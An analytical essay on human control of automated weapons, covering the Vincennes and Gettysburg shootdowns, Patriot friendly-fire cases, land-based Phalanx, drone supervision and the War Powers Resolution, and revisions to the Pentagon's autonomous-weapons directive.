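The radio warnings were the last safeguard, and they depended on the pilot listening. Vincennes sent five on a military frequency, although the task force's briefing had told ships that commercial aircraft would not answer there. Vincennes and Sides sent another four on the civilian distress frequency. The messages gave a course and speed, which did not make clear which aircraft they were for, and the airliner's pilots were busy with two air traffic control centres and probably not monitoring the channel. Vincennes could not easily reach those centres because its one suitable radio had to stay on the distress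 frequency. Rogers, the captain, also ordered his crew to point a fire-control radar at the aircraft, but airliners, unlike fighters, normally have no equipment to detect its signal. An officer kept pressing the wrong buttons, and the radar was not assigned until after Rogers had turned the firing key.

In the month before the shootdown, 125 of the task force's 150 challenges went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. The Navy had carried over, unchanged, a warning procedure that worked best with military pilots.

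The case also complicates the idea that a crew on the spot will exercise better control than a remote one. The gunfight put Rogers's crew under pressure and gave them a reason to expect an attack. Sailors aboard Sides, which was about 18 miles away and not fighting gunboats, identified the same track as a commercial flight, and their captain judged it no threat to his ship.

The crew's version became the Pentagon's first public account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe initially said the plane had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor. Fogarty's recommendations dealt mainly with the operators' equipment and training. He wanted altitude shown on the large screens, a transponder display that followed the selected track automatically, and missile exercises in which some drones flew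 like airliners. He recommended no change to the rules of engagement, although Crist promised to correct the instruction to label every track from Iran as an assumed enemy.

### Patriot: from aircraft to missiles

Unlike Aegis, whose surroundings changed, Patriot first had to deal with a new kind of target. According to CSIS's *Patriot*, the Army initially designed the system to shoot down aircraft and later adapted it for ballistic missiles. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second takes 120 seconds to cover 30 kilometres, while a missile flying at 1,500 metres a second takes 20 seconds.

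The crew gets less time than that, because the interceptor needs time to reach the target. Suppose it must hit the target at least 10 kilometres out and takes 10 seconds to get there. The target then has 20 kilometres to cover before the hit, which takes the aircraft 80 seconds and the missile about 13. Subtracting the interceptor's flight time leaves the crew 70 seconds to decide about the aircraft and roughly three about the missile. The missile is six times as fast as the aircraft, but it leaves only about a twentieth of the decision time. An operator who needs ten seconds to notice a track, judge it and press a button can approve a shot at the aircraft in time, but not at the missile.

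Patriot already had an automatic mode that could work at this speed. An engineer told Hawley that the contractor had adapted the mode's logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost any risk of error seemed acceptable in a nuclear war, and there was little else at that altitude to hit by mistake. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where aircraft fly. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, it issued guidance telling crews not to use automatic mode.

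Upgrades from 1988 let Patriot engage short-range ballistic missiles, and crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley writes that there were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but that the Army left the war convinced the mode worked. It then cut training and put less experienced crews at the consoles. The Army had relaxed its original guidance, a reasonable change for ballistic missiles, but crews later used the same setting in skies full of aircraft.

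### Three friendly-fire events in Iraq

The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 was almost the opposite of the attack that automatic mode was designed for. Patriot's role was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. It had no assigned role against aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles during 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each engagement. Coalition forces had about 60 Patriot units. If every unit had detected every sortie, they would have made almost 2.5 million detections, and an error rate of one in a million would still have produced two or three mistakes.

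The board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because at least eight of the nine engagements worked. Hawley counts 11 engagements, including two against friendly aircraft. Although such errors were rare relative to the number of flights, the error rate per engagement is the better guide for an operator deciding whether to trust a classification when the system is about to fire.

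On 23 March, local time, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a British board of inquiry. The Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. Its criteria covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, although the known threat from Iraq would have justified much narrower ones. The battery queried the aircraft's transponder and got no answer. The board concluded that the transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the crew no warning. There were procedures for returning without a working transponder, but the crew could follow them only if they knew theirs had failed.

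All coalition aircraft used a second, unencrypted transponder mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. A wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly. They had about a minute to decide. The board found that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if the crew had waited, but they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

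Automatic classification and early firing make sense when a crew has a few seconds, but this crew had a minute, which was enough time to ask a question if there had been someone to ask. The Air Force normally controlled Patriot's engagements, but the rules let a battery fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence. Once the computer had classified the Tornado as one, the crew broke no rule by firing without outside approval.

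In the next incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked a US F-16, and the pilot bombed its radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The Defense Science Board found that the pilot had thought the battery was an enemy missile site. Better supervision inside the battery might have prevented the tracking error, but the pilot also needed to know where friendly batteries were.

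After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so Patriot units kept their launchers on standby. This let the system stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. In early April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. According to Hawley, the officer in charge at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. He did not know, or did not remember, that the batteries below him were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot died.

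The standby rule was a hurried attempt to restore the missing human check, and on paper it did. But one switch now had two functions. The officer understood "ready" as a stage of preparation, while that setting also allowed a launcher in automatic mode to fire. Such a safeguard works only if its operator knows the setting of every machine it controls.

### Why supervision failed

After the war, a general asked Hawley's organisation how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks this asks too much of people. Those who only watch a system, rather than control it directly, lose track of what is happening and take longer to step in. Patriot made the problem worse because its automatic mode gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement. The Army had trained crews in rote drills and encouraged them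 to trust the software, so they had little practice in noticing when it was wrong. Hawley writes that a supervised system run by such a crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

Hawley says he warned the Army about much of this in an unpublished 1992 paper. If so, his account is more persuasive than an explanation devised only after the accidents. He also objects to an Army board's recommendation to reprimand the officer in the F/A-18 case for not aborting the missile in flight. He considers this hindsight bias, because the board knew by then that the target was false.

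Others put more weight on equipment. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the Tornado's misidentification to its failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed procedure. The Defense Science Board put the poor performance of Mode IV first among its findings and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it, since many exercises had shown the same weakness. It also found that Patriot, Aegis and the AWACS radar aircraft were far from sharing data reliably. The British board also listed faulty procedures among the contributing factors, such as return routes planned without regard to where the Patriot batteries were.

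Equipment failure is a strong explanation for the Tornado engagement, which the British board concluded a working Mode IV reply would have prevented. It is a weaker explanation for the F/A-18, because the system was firing at a ballistic missile that did not exist, and a perfect transponder on the aircraft would not have removed the false track. Better links between radars might have exposed it, but the officer would still have misunderstood the launcher setting. Pointing to a broken transponder also does not fully rebut Hawley, since coping with broken equipment is one of the main reasons to have a supervisor. The Defense Science Board itself agreed with him on part of the remedy, and recommended new software, displays and training that would give operators more control.

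As a remedy, Hawley wants crews with real expertise, who have learned from hard cases when to trust the system. But he also says it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, which suggests that training can reduce such failures but not end them. A large missile attack could overwhelm crews who approve each shot or distrust the system too much, so he does not want to abolish automatic mode, and the practical question is when to use it.

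After the F/A-18 was lost in 2003, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval for each engagement. Crews could no longer shoot down a misclassified aircraft on their own authority, as had happened with the Tornado. But ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to obtain approval, so the rule also took Patriot largely out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the coalition, so the rule was never tested. Similar restrictions still applied in 2017. By then, the Army had added checks on engagement decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley reported that training was not much longer and that the same kinds of error still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

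### Phalanx at sea and on land

The Phalanx gun is an example of a more deliberate way to move an automated weapon to a new setting. On a ship, it is the last defence against incoming missiles. *Last line of defense*, a page by its maker, RTX, lists search, detection, threat evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment among the gun's functions. A person can still stop it from firing. On the day of the shootdown, one of Vincennes's two Phalanx mounts was out of order and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" switched on. Like the Patriot launchers on standby, the second gun could track a target but not shoot at it.

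At sea, Phalanx rounds that miss usually fall in the water. This limits the danger to bystanders, so the Navy could use solid armour-piercing ammunition that keeps going until it falls. In 2004, the US Army needed protection against rockets and mortar shells hitting its bases in Iraq, and it put Phalanx on land. The Army handbook *Weapon Systems 2011* dates the fielding of the guns from 2005 to 2007. Around a base, rounds that missed could fall on the people the gun was protecting or on a neighbouring town.

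Raytheon, which made the gun, acknowledged in a 2007 presentation that the standard naval ammunition could be lethal in this setting. The land version therefore fires explosive rounds that destroy themselves in the air, about 2,300 metres from the gun, if they hit nothing. This is a clear case of a *rebuilt* safeguard. Safety on a ship had depended on the empty sea around it, a condition nobody had needed to write down, and the new round replaced part of that protection before the land version went into service.

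Self-destructing rounds protect people on the ground but do not reduce the danger to a friendly helicopter within range, so the airspace needs to be checked before the gun fires. The Army connected the guns to separate radars and to the command network of its short-range air defences, which gave crews a wider view than the gun's own radar could. RTX says control stations on a later version let operators look at a target and identify it before engaging.

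Approval to fire is less fixed. Raytheon's presentation lists "man-in-the-loop", autonomous and integrated operation, so whether a person approves each burst depends on how a unit sets up the gun. A mortar shell may be in the air for well under a minute, and a crew that needs most of that time to check for helicopters may have to let it land. Clearing the airspace in advance would ease this conflict, but only as long as aircraft stayed out. The ammunition protects people on the ground in every mode, but aircraft are still safe only if people follow procedures and pay attention.

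### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Thirty-six years after the Vincennes, another American Aegis cruiser fired on aircraft that posed no threat to it. On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, USS Gettysburg was operating in the Red Sea with the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. Its crew mistook two of the carrier's F/A-18 fighters for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired two missiles at them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. One missile hit and the other narrowly missed. The crew of the lost aircraft ejected and were rescued.

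The mistake resembles the Tornado case more than the Vincennes case. Again, a crew expecting missiles mistook friendly aircraft for missiles, which left less time for questions than if it had classified them as aircraft. The mistake was harder to excuse than the Vincennes's in 1988, because the aircraft came from a carrier in Gettysburg's own group and its crew did not have to guess how foreign airlines usually flew.

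The Navy released its 152-page investigation on 4 December 2025. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a rapid series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and equipment failures. The Navy's summary, reproduced by Seawaves, begins with a lack of integrated training. According to a press account carried by Ubiratã Online, the captain had lost awareness of the situation and his team could not help him regain it.

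Fogarty had asked the Navy to train its crews for crowded skies, and the Defense Science Board had asked for air-defence systems that share information. The Gettysburg findings suggest that neither recommendation had become routine practice on this ship. They do not show that the Navy learned nothing, because one shootdown is little evidence of how many aircraft other crews identified correctly during months of attacks in the Red Sea. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* points out that the fighting there had also put crews in ships' combat information centres under heavy strain.

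The Navy's standard for judging a captain's decision did change. In 1988, Fogarty asked whether Rogers had acted reasonably on what he believed, and found that he had. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) records that the Pentagon withdrew an administrative censure that had followed the shootdown. The Gettysburg investigators measured the captain's decision against all the information available to him. They found it "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted by Task & Purpose, and added that action at multiple levels could have prevented it. Rogers might have fared worse by that standard, because his ship's own data showed an airliner climbing.

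The stricter standard gives a captain more reason to check what his team tells him, but not more time or a better-trained team. A senior Navy official told reporters that the service had taken action against all the operators involved, and that this could include withdrawing a sailor's watch qualification until he or she requalified. Fixing the lack of integrated training would require changing the fleet's schedule, which the operators do not set.

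## Aircraft without crews and rules that assumed people at risk

The two aviators whom Gettysburg shot down in 2024 survived because they ejected. If the Navy had flown a drone that night, it would have lost only the aircraft. Many rules on the use of force rest on the assumption that an armed force puts its own people in danger when it fights. That assumption weakened in 2001, when the United States began flying armed Predator drones over Afghanistan.

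### The crew on the ground

A pilot and a sensor operator fly a Predator from a ground station that may be on another continent. The sensor operator aims the camera and the targeting laser. Their commands and the aircraft's video travel by satellite, with a delay of a second or more. That delay is too long for a safe landing, so a separate crew near the runway handles take-offs and landings by direct radio.

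The crew still decides whether to fire each missile, so a human stays in the loop. In some ways they can judge better than Captain Rogers could aboard Vincennes, because nobody is shooting at them and they may have watched the target for hours. But they see only what the camera points at, and they now control the aircraft through a radio link.

Engineers therefore had to decide in advance what the aircraft would do if contact failed. A typical plan for this lost-link behaviour runs as follows:

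1. The aircraft waits for a set time, since most interruptions are short.
2. It then flies a stored route, often climbing first to find a signal.
3. It circles at a chosen point while the crew tries to reconnect.
4. If they fail, it flies to a place where another crew can take over by direct radio, or where it can crash safely.

The plan replaces some of a pilot's judgement, but only if the crew updates it as the aircraft moves and the software carries it out. In September 2009, a US fighter shot down a Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, after the crew lost control of the drone and it headed for the edge of Afghan airspace. In August 2010, a Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone lost its link in Maryland, failed to follow its return plan because of a software fault, and flew into restricted airspace near Washington. Both losses of contact were accidental, which is easier to handle than the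 deliberate jamming that small drones later faced in Ukraine.

The Air Force also tried to have each pilot control more aircraft. In the 2000s it developed a station from which one pilot could control up to four Predators, with a sensor operator for each. This works while the aircraft are cruising, but more than one may need the pilot at once. If each needs the pilot's full attention a tenth of the time, at random moments, two or more will need it at once about 5% of the time. If each needs it a fifth of the time, that happens about 18% of the time. Overlaps are more likely in combat, because bad weather or a battle below can affect all four aircraft together. A pilot preparing a strike has to hand over the other aircraft or leave them circling.

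### Control of a weapon and control of a war

Better links and more pilots would improve the operator's control of the weapon, but not the legislature's control over whether the campaign should happen. A drone crew can carefully approve every shot in a campaign that Congress never authorised. It is also possible for Congress to authorise a war in which some weapons fire by themselves.

The main US safeguard for legislative control is the War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed over President Nixon's veto in 1973. A president who sends forces into "hostilities" without authorisation must report to Congress within 48 hours. The president must withdraw the forces within 60 days of the report unless Congress approves the operation, but can claim up to 30 more days.

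The War Powers Resolution's clock matters because it lets Congress stop an operation by doing nothing. Congress's other tools are weaker. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) explains that a 1983 Supreme Court decision cast doubt on resolutions that bypass the president's signature, so in practice Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to overcome a veto. If an operation does not count as hostilities, the clock does not apply, and the operation can continue unless Congress acts to stop it.

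Congress did not define "hostilities." A House committee report called the term "somewhat broader in scope" than armed conflict and said it included a confrontation "in which no shots have been fired" but armed conflict was a clear danger. In 1975, government lawyers read it more narrowly, requiring US units to be "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with hostile ones. That reading still covered most large bombing campaigns of the time, because an enemy under attack could usually shoot at the bombers. It fits drone strikes poorly, because they can kill many people without any exchange of fire.

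### Libya, 2011

President Obama reported the US intervention in Libya to Congress in March 2011. On 4 April the United States handed command to NATO and moved into a supporting role, but its operations continued past the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit. Government lawyers disagreed about whether the operations were "hostilities" and therefore subject to that limit. According to JURIST's *US Involvement and the War Powers Resolution*, Caroline Krass, acting head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, told Obama that they were. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, and the White House counsel told him they were not, and Obama sided with them.

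Koh defended the decision before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in *Libya and War Powers* (2011). He relied on the combined limits on the mission, the exposure of US forces, the risk of escalation and the military means. On exposure, he said there had been no US casualties, no threat of significant ones and no active exchanges of fire. The means included Predator strikes "against discrete targets".

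Koh used the statute's wording to argue that the low risk to Americans mattered. The clock applies when a president introduces armed forces "into hostilities", which he read as a sign that Congress was mainly concerned with dangers to U.S. troops. Congress had also feared a war from which it could not easily withdraw them. With no ground troops in Libya, both dangers were small. Koh denied that his theory implied that the deaths of others didn't matter, and added that if any of the four limits had been missing, "a different legal conclusion might have been drawn".

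Koh's argument was weakest on the 1973 committee report. He quoted its sentence saying that "hostilities" was broader than armed conflict, but said it gave no clear direction on what either term meant. The report's next sentence does give some direction, because it includes a confrontation before any shots are fired as an example of hostilities. In *Questions for the Record Submitted to Legal Adviser Harold Hongju Koh* (2011), Koh also accepted that US forces were in an "armed conflict" in Libya under international law. On the committee's broader definition, the operation would therefore count as hostilities too. Koh had better support from Senator Jacob Javits, one of the law's main sponsors, who had admitted in 1973 that the term was vague and said the decision "would be for the President to make".

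The Senate committee rejected Koh's reading and approved a text stating that the Libyan operations, explicitly including strikes by uncrewed aircraft, were hostilities. The House refused both to authorise the intervention and to cut off its funds.

### The boat strikes, 2025

On 2 September 2025, US forces began killing people on boats in the Caribbean that the government said were smuggling drugs. They later extended the campaign to the eastern Pacific. The White House reported the first strike to Congress two days later, so the War Powers Resolution's 60-day period ended on 3 November.

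*Justice Department tells Congress Trump doesn’t need its approval for military strikes* (Lyngaas) cites two congressional sources who said that, shortly before the deadline, T. Elliot Gaiser, head of the Office of Legal Counsel, told selected lawmakers that the strikes did not meet the definition of hostilities. On deadline day, a senior official explained to reporters that, "even at its broadest", the law applied to placing US service members "in harm's way" (Roll Call, *WH*, 2025). Drones launched from naval vessels carried out most of the strikes, from too far away for anyone on the boats to threaten Americans.

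Low exposure had been one of Koh's four limits, and the official now made it carry most of the argument. By late October 2026, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Pacific Ocean, killing 5 people* (2026), the campaign had killed at least 240 people in more than 70 strikes. Measured against Koh's own list, it looks quite unlike Libya:

| Koh's limit | Libya after 4 April 2011 | Boat strikes |
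|---|---|---|
| Mission | Supporting role in a NATO operation with a UN mandate | US campaign on the president's own authority |
| Exposure of US forces | No casualties or ground troops | Drones fired from beyond the boats' reach |
| Escalation | No ground troops, little chance of a wider war | A separate US operation captured Venezuela's president in January 2026 |
| Means | Mainly intelligence and refuelling, with some drone strikes | Repeated lethal strikes for more than a year |

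Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration’s Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* sets out the main legal objections. Administrations of both parties had reported strikes that put few Americans at risk, such as the cruise missile attacks on Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998. The government also maintained that it was in an armed conflict with the smugglers, which is hard to reconcile with denying that there were hostilities, because Congress considered "hostilities" the broader term. And Congress passed the law while it was trying to end Nixon's bombing of Cambodia, so it can hardly have meant to exclude air strikes.

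The bombers in the Cambodian example had crews, so the example shows that Congress meant to cover air strikes, but not what it would have thought of strikes that endangered no American. The reports to Congress are also imperfect evidence, because presidents usually avoid saying outright that hostilities have begun. But the boat campaign is an unusually clear case. Just Security points out that the law's other grounds for a report, which concern sending combat-equipped troops to a foreign country, did not apply. The same kind of strike therefore seems to have counted as hostilities in September and stopped counting in November. Koh could point to the handover to NATO as a change in the operation, but nothing comparable had happened in the Caribbean.

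The government also had older opinions to cite, including one from 1984 in which Assistant Attorney General Theodore Olson wrote that the executive branch had never accepted the Resolution as a "legally binding definition" of the president's power to deploy forces. That position supports a president who disputes the Resolution's authority, but it does not help define "hostilities."

This is a clear case of a *reinterpreted* safeguard. Whether it also eroded depends on what the law was for. If the purpose was only to keep American troops out of danger, drones serve it well. If Congress also wanted a say in whether the country fights, the new reading defeats that purpose, increasingly so as weapons improve. When fighting required crews, danger to Americans was a workable sign that the country was at war, but a drone campaign can grow without putting Americans in danger.

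### Congress and the courts in 2026

The House narrowly rejected a resolution to withdraw US forces from the campaign on 17 December 2025, by 216 votes to 210, according to Voteview's *119th Congress > House > Vote 344* (2025). Senior Democrats introduced another resolution on the first anniversary of the strikes. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Ranking Members Meeks, Smith, Himes, and Thompson Introduce War Powers Resolution* (2026) called the campaign "extrajudicial killings". The strikes continued, and by early December they had killed at least 248 people, according to an Associated Press count in Inquisitr's *US military strike kills 2 aboard alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026).

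Congress acted differently over the war with Iran that began in February 2026. The administration admitted that hostilities had begun but argued on 1 May that a ceasefire had "terminated" them. By then, the war had killed 13 US service members. In June the Senate joined the House in voting to halt the war (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*). The House voted again in July to end it, days after four more Americans died (Roll Call, 2026, *Resolution calling on Trump to end Iran war approved in House*). This contrast fits the idea that American casualties prompt Congress to assert itself, although the Iran war was also far larger and costlier than the boat strikes.

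Much of the legal reasoning for the boat strikes remains secret. The Office of Legal Counsel's memorandum on them is dated 5 September 2025, nearly two months before Gaiser's briefing, so it should not be taken for a written version of the argument about hostilities. Civil liberties groups sued to obtain it. In September 2026, a federal judge found that the government had adopted the memorandum as its "working law", but that the privilege for presidential communications might still protect it. He ordered officials to tell him who had seen it. They asked him to withdraw the order, but he refused, calling their arguments "baseless" (Engelmayer, 2026, *Opinion & Order*).

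### When an empty aircraft restrains force

The absence of a crew can also prevent violence. In June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. The two governments disagreed about whether it had entered Iranian airspace. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian radar and missile sites, then called them off. He said a general had told him the strikes would kill about 150 people, which he called "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". He had already told reporters that a person on board would have made a big difference.

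An Iranian commander said his forces had also spared a crewed American patrol plane nearby. If so, both sides treated an uncrewed aircraft as something they could lose or destroy without starting a war. That may make such aircraft more tempting targets, but it gives leaders more room to stop afterwards. Trump may have had reasons beyond the one he gave publicly, and the United States reportedly carried out a cyberattack on Iranian military computers instead. Still, when a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor that December, US air strikes killed about 25 militia fighters within days.

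In 2019, Trump took into account the Iranians who would die. But in 2025, his administration considered only danger to Americans when deciding whether its actions counted as hostilities, so the danger to the people on the boats did not affect the decision.

### Can an uncrewed craft defend itself?

US rules of engagement give a commander the right and the duty to defend the unit, and other US forces nearby, against a hostile act or a clear intention to commit one. The commander does not have to ask permission first, because people could die during the wait. That reason mostly does not apply when an aircraft has nobody aboard.

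On 29 August 2022, an Iranian Revolutionary Guards ship in the Persian Gulf began towing a US Saildrone, a small, unarmed, wind-driven vessel that carries cameras and other sensors. The US Navy sent a patrol ship and a helicopter, and the Iranians released the drone after about four hours. Days later, an Iranian frigate seized two more in the Red Sea, saying they were a danger to shipping. Two American destroyers confronted the frigate, and Iran returned the drones the next day without a shot fired in either incident, though US officials said the drones' cameras were missing.

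The United States had a good legal claim to get its property back. Under the law of the sea, other states may not seize a vessel that a government uses for non-commercial purposes. But that rule does not settle how much force the owner may use to keep the vessel. It is also unclear whether a drone can be a warship, since the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship partly by its crew, who must be "under regular armed forces discipline". The maritime lawyer Craig Allen has described this as a dispute between formalists and functionalists. Formalists read the crew requirement literally, while functionalists can count the operators ashore as the crew or consider the work the vessel does.

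Even a functionalist reading would not make the loss of a drone equivalent to the loss of sailors. The case for force is stronger when the drone protects people, for example by giving a crewed ship its only warning of a missile attack, because the commander would then be defending the ship's crew. Where only equipment is at stake, a useful comparison is the Pentagon's rules for security guards, which generally allow lethal force to protect property only if it is vital to national security or inherently dangerous. A Saildrone would probably not qualify, although a vessel loaded with missiles might.

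In 2022, the Navy could send crewed ships whose captains could see the Iranians, talk to them and wait. An armed uncrewed vessel far from help might have to either let a boarding party take its weapons or fire on people to save a machine. The Pentagon's 2023 directive already exempts some automatic defences of uncrewed craft from senior review, but only against materiel targets.

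## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2026

The exemption for automatic defences on uncrewed craft comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on weapons that can choose their own targets. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the first version in November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, replaced it in January 2023, and President Trump ordered another rewrite in June 2026. A directive is an internal order, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress.

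Both versions of the directive cover guided munitions that can select targets, and armed aircraft, ships and vehicles with or without crews. Neither covers mines, cyber weapons, munitions that an operator guides by hand, or unarmed craft such as the Saildrones that Iran seized in 2022.

### Judgment without approval of each shot

The directive's central requirement has not changed since 2012. Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the yearly defence bill, quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who writes that this does not require manual control of the weapon but does require people to be involved in deciding "how, when, where, and why" to use it. Someone must assess the surroundings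 and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. Sayler's explanation is better than the common reading, which Colonel Pelini shared in 2021, that a human must approve each attack.

Suppose a commander wants to stop enemy drone boats from crossing a strait. She checks the shipping traffic, confirms that the fishing fleet is in port, and launches a weapon that may attack anything resembling a drone boat within a ten-kilometre square for the next hour. Nobody approves the individual attacks, but she has judged the time, the place and the kind of target. If the fishing fleet sails after 20 minutes, her judgement is out of date. The directive partly addresses this by requiring weapons to complete their attacks within the time the commander intended, or else to stop or get an operator's input. The 2023 version added limits on area. A tight limit on time or area keeps some human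 control even when nobody is watching the weapon.

Neither version defines "appropriate". The vagueness is useful in practice because a ship's gun facing a salvo of missiles and a drone searching for tanks need different kinds of supervision, and a rule strict enough for the drone could make the gun useless. ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which the advocacy group sent to the two armed services committees in Congress, objects that an undefined phrase in a policy the Pentagon can rewrite at any time is too little protection in matters of life and death. The phrase also makes reinterpretation hard to detect, because an official who accepts less human involvement on a new platform can call that level appropriate for the platform without changing the text.

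### The senior review

The review of new weapons is more concrete. Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials at two points. Under the 2023 text, the review works like this:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design and the test plans. They check that the weapon leaves room for human judgement, stays within the commander's limits, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Lawyers must also have completed a preliminary review.
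2. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official, and the reviewers look for results. Tests must have shown that trained operators can use the displays and procedures to exercise judgement, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use.

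The second review could catch a weapon whose controls look adequate on paper but fail with a real crew. That was roughly Patriot's problem in 2003, when crews could stop the system but had too little training to know when to do so. But Patriot would probably have been exempt from the review. Since 2012, the Pentagon has exempted supervised automatic weapons that defend bases and ships with people on them, a category that fits Patriot, Phalanx and Aegis in their usual defensive roles. These weapons still need testing, training and legal review, but a clean safety record can't be the reason for the exemption, because Patriot crews had already shot down friendly aircraft and an Aegis crew had shot down an airliner.

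In urgent cases, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review.

### What changed in 2023

The Department of Defense issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and replaced it in 2023. The two published versions differ most in their exemptions and in what happens after a weapon changes.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic defence of crewed bases and craft | Exempt from senior review if operators supervise it, the attack is time-critical or a saturation attack, and the weapon does not select humans as targets | Exempt on similar terms, against materiel targets only. The weapon may also be somewhere else and defend the base or craft through a network |
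| Automatic defence of uncrewed craft | Not exempt | Exempt if operators supervise it and the targets are materiel |
| Semi-autonomous weapons | Exempt. On uncrewed platforms, they must not choose new targets after losing communications | Exempt if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously |
| Non-lethal attacks on equipment, such as jamming | Exempt | Exempt |
| Changes to a weapon after its first operational tests | New testing | New testing, and a new senior review if an approved weapon has changed substantially |
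| Waiver in urgent cases | Cannot remove the legal review | Lacks the sentence protecting the legal review |

Some of the new wording is stricter. A drone with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode now clearly needs the senior review, even if its unit plans to use only the semi-autonomous mode. But the exemption still depends on intent, so software that could choose targets may not need review if officials don't intend to use it that way.

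The change to the waiver is probably less serious than it looks, because a separate clause still requires the armed services to ensure that lawyers review each weapon they buy or modify, and the waiver does not extend to that clause. But the 2023 text makes a waiver easier to start, because any one of four officials can request it. The 2012 text named the three reviewing officials together, which suggests they had to request it jointly.

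### One gun on two ships

A destroyer with 300 people aboard may have an automatic gun that one of them can stop at any time. Both versions of the directive exempt this arrangement from senior review.

Now the Navy puts the same gun on a vessel with no crew, and the operator supervises it from shore. Under the 2012 text, the gun would have lost its exemption, which covered only "manned" installations and platforms. The Navy could have sought approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding, or it could have made the gun semi-autonomous, so that the operator chose each target. Choosing each target might have been too slow against missiles. Under the 2023 text, the gun is exempt and needs none of those approvals.

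The new exemption is even wider than the destroyer's. Suppose an enemy surveillance drone circles slowly, ten kilometres away, for an hour. A gun on the destroyer that chose and shot such drones by itself would not be exempt, because this is neither a time-critical attack nor a saturation attack. The clause on uncrewed craft requires only that the weapon be defending the vessel. The directive's flow chart repeats this difference, so it is probably not a drafting mistake. Perhaps the drafters thought that a crew has time to deal with a slow threat, while a vessel with nobody aboard may need automatic protection against almost anything. But a vessel needs that protection most when its operator has a poor link to it, which is also when the operator is least able to supervise the gun.

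The limit to materiel targets does not seem to protect people aboard ships or aircraft. The directive uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of "materiel", which includes both. The gun is therefore not allowed to select a swimmer as a target, but it seems to be allowed to select a speedboat with four people in it. The operator must still follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, which leave open how much force anyone may use to save a vessel with no one aboard.

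The 2023 text makes the most sense in a third arrangement, where the crewless vessel sails ahead of the destroyer and its gun shoots down missiles aimed at the destroyer. The 2012 text exempted only "onboard" defence, so this gun would have needed the senior review even though it was protecting 300 people. The 2023 text also exempts defence through a network. Moving the gun to another hull is a poor reason to treat it differently if it protects the same people from the same missiles, although its supervisor now depends on a data link.

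The 2023 text omits the 2012 rule on lost communications, but two other provisions partly cover the same problem. A drone designed to start choosing its own targets when the enemy jams it has an autonomous mode, so it needs the senior review. The glossary defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can end an engagement even if the weapon system fails, and it lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure.

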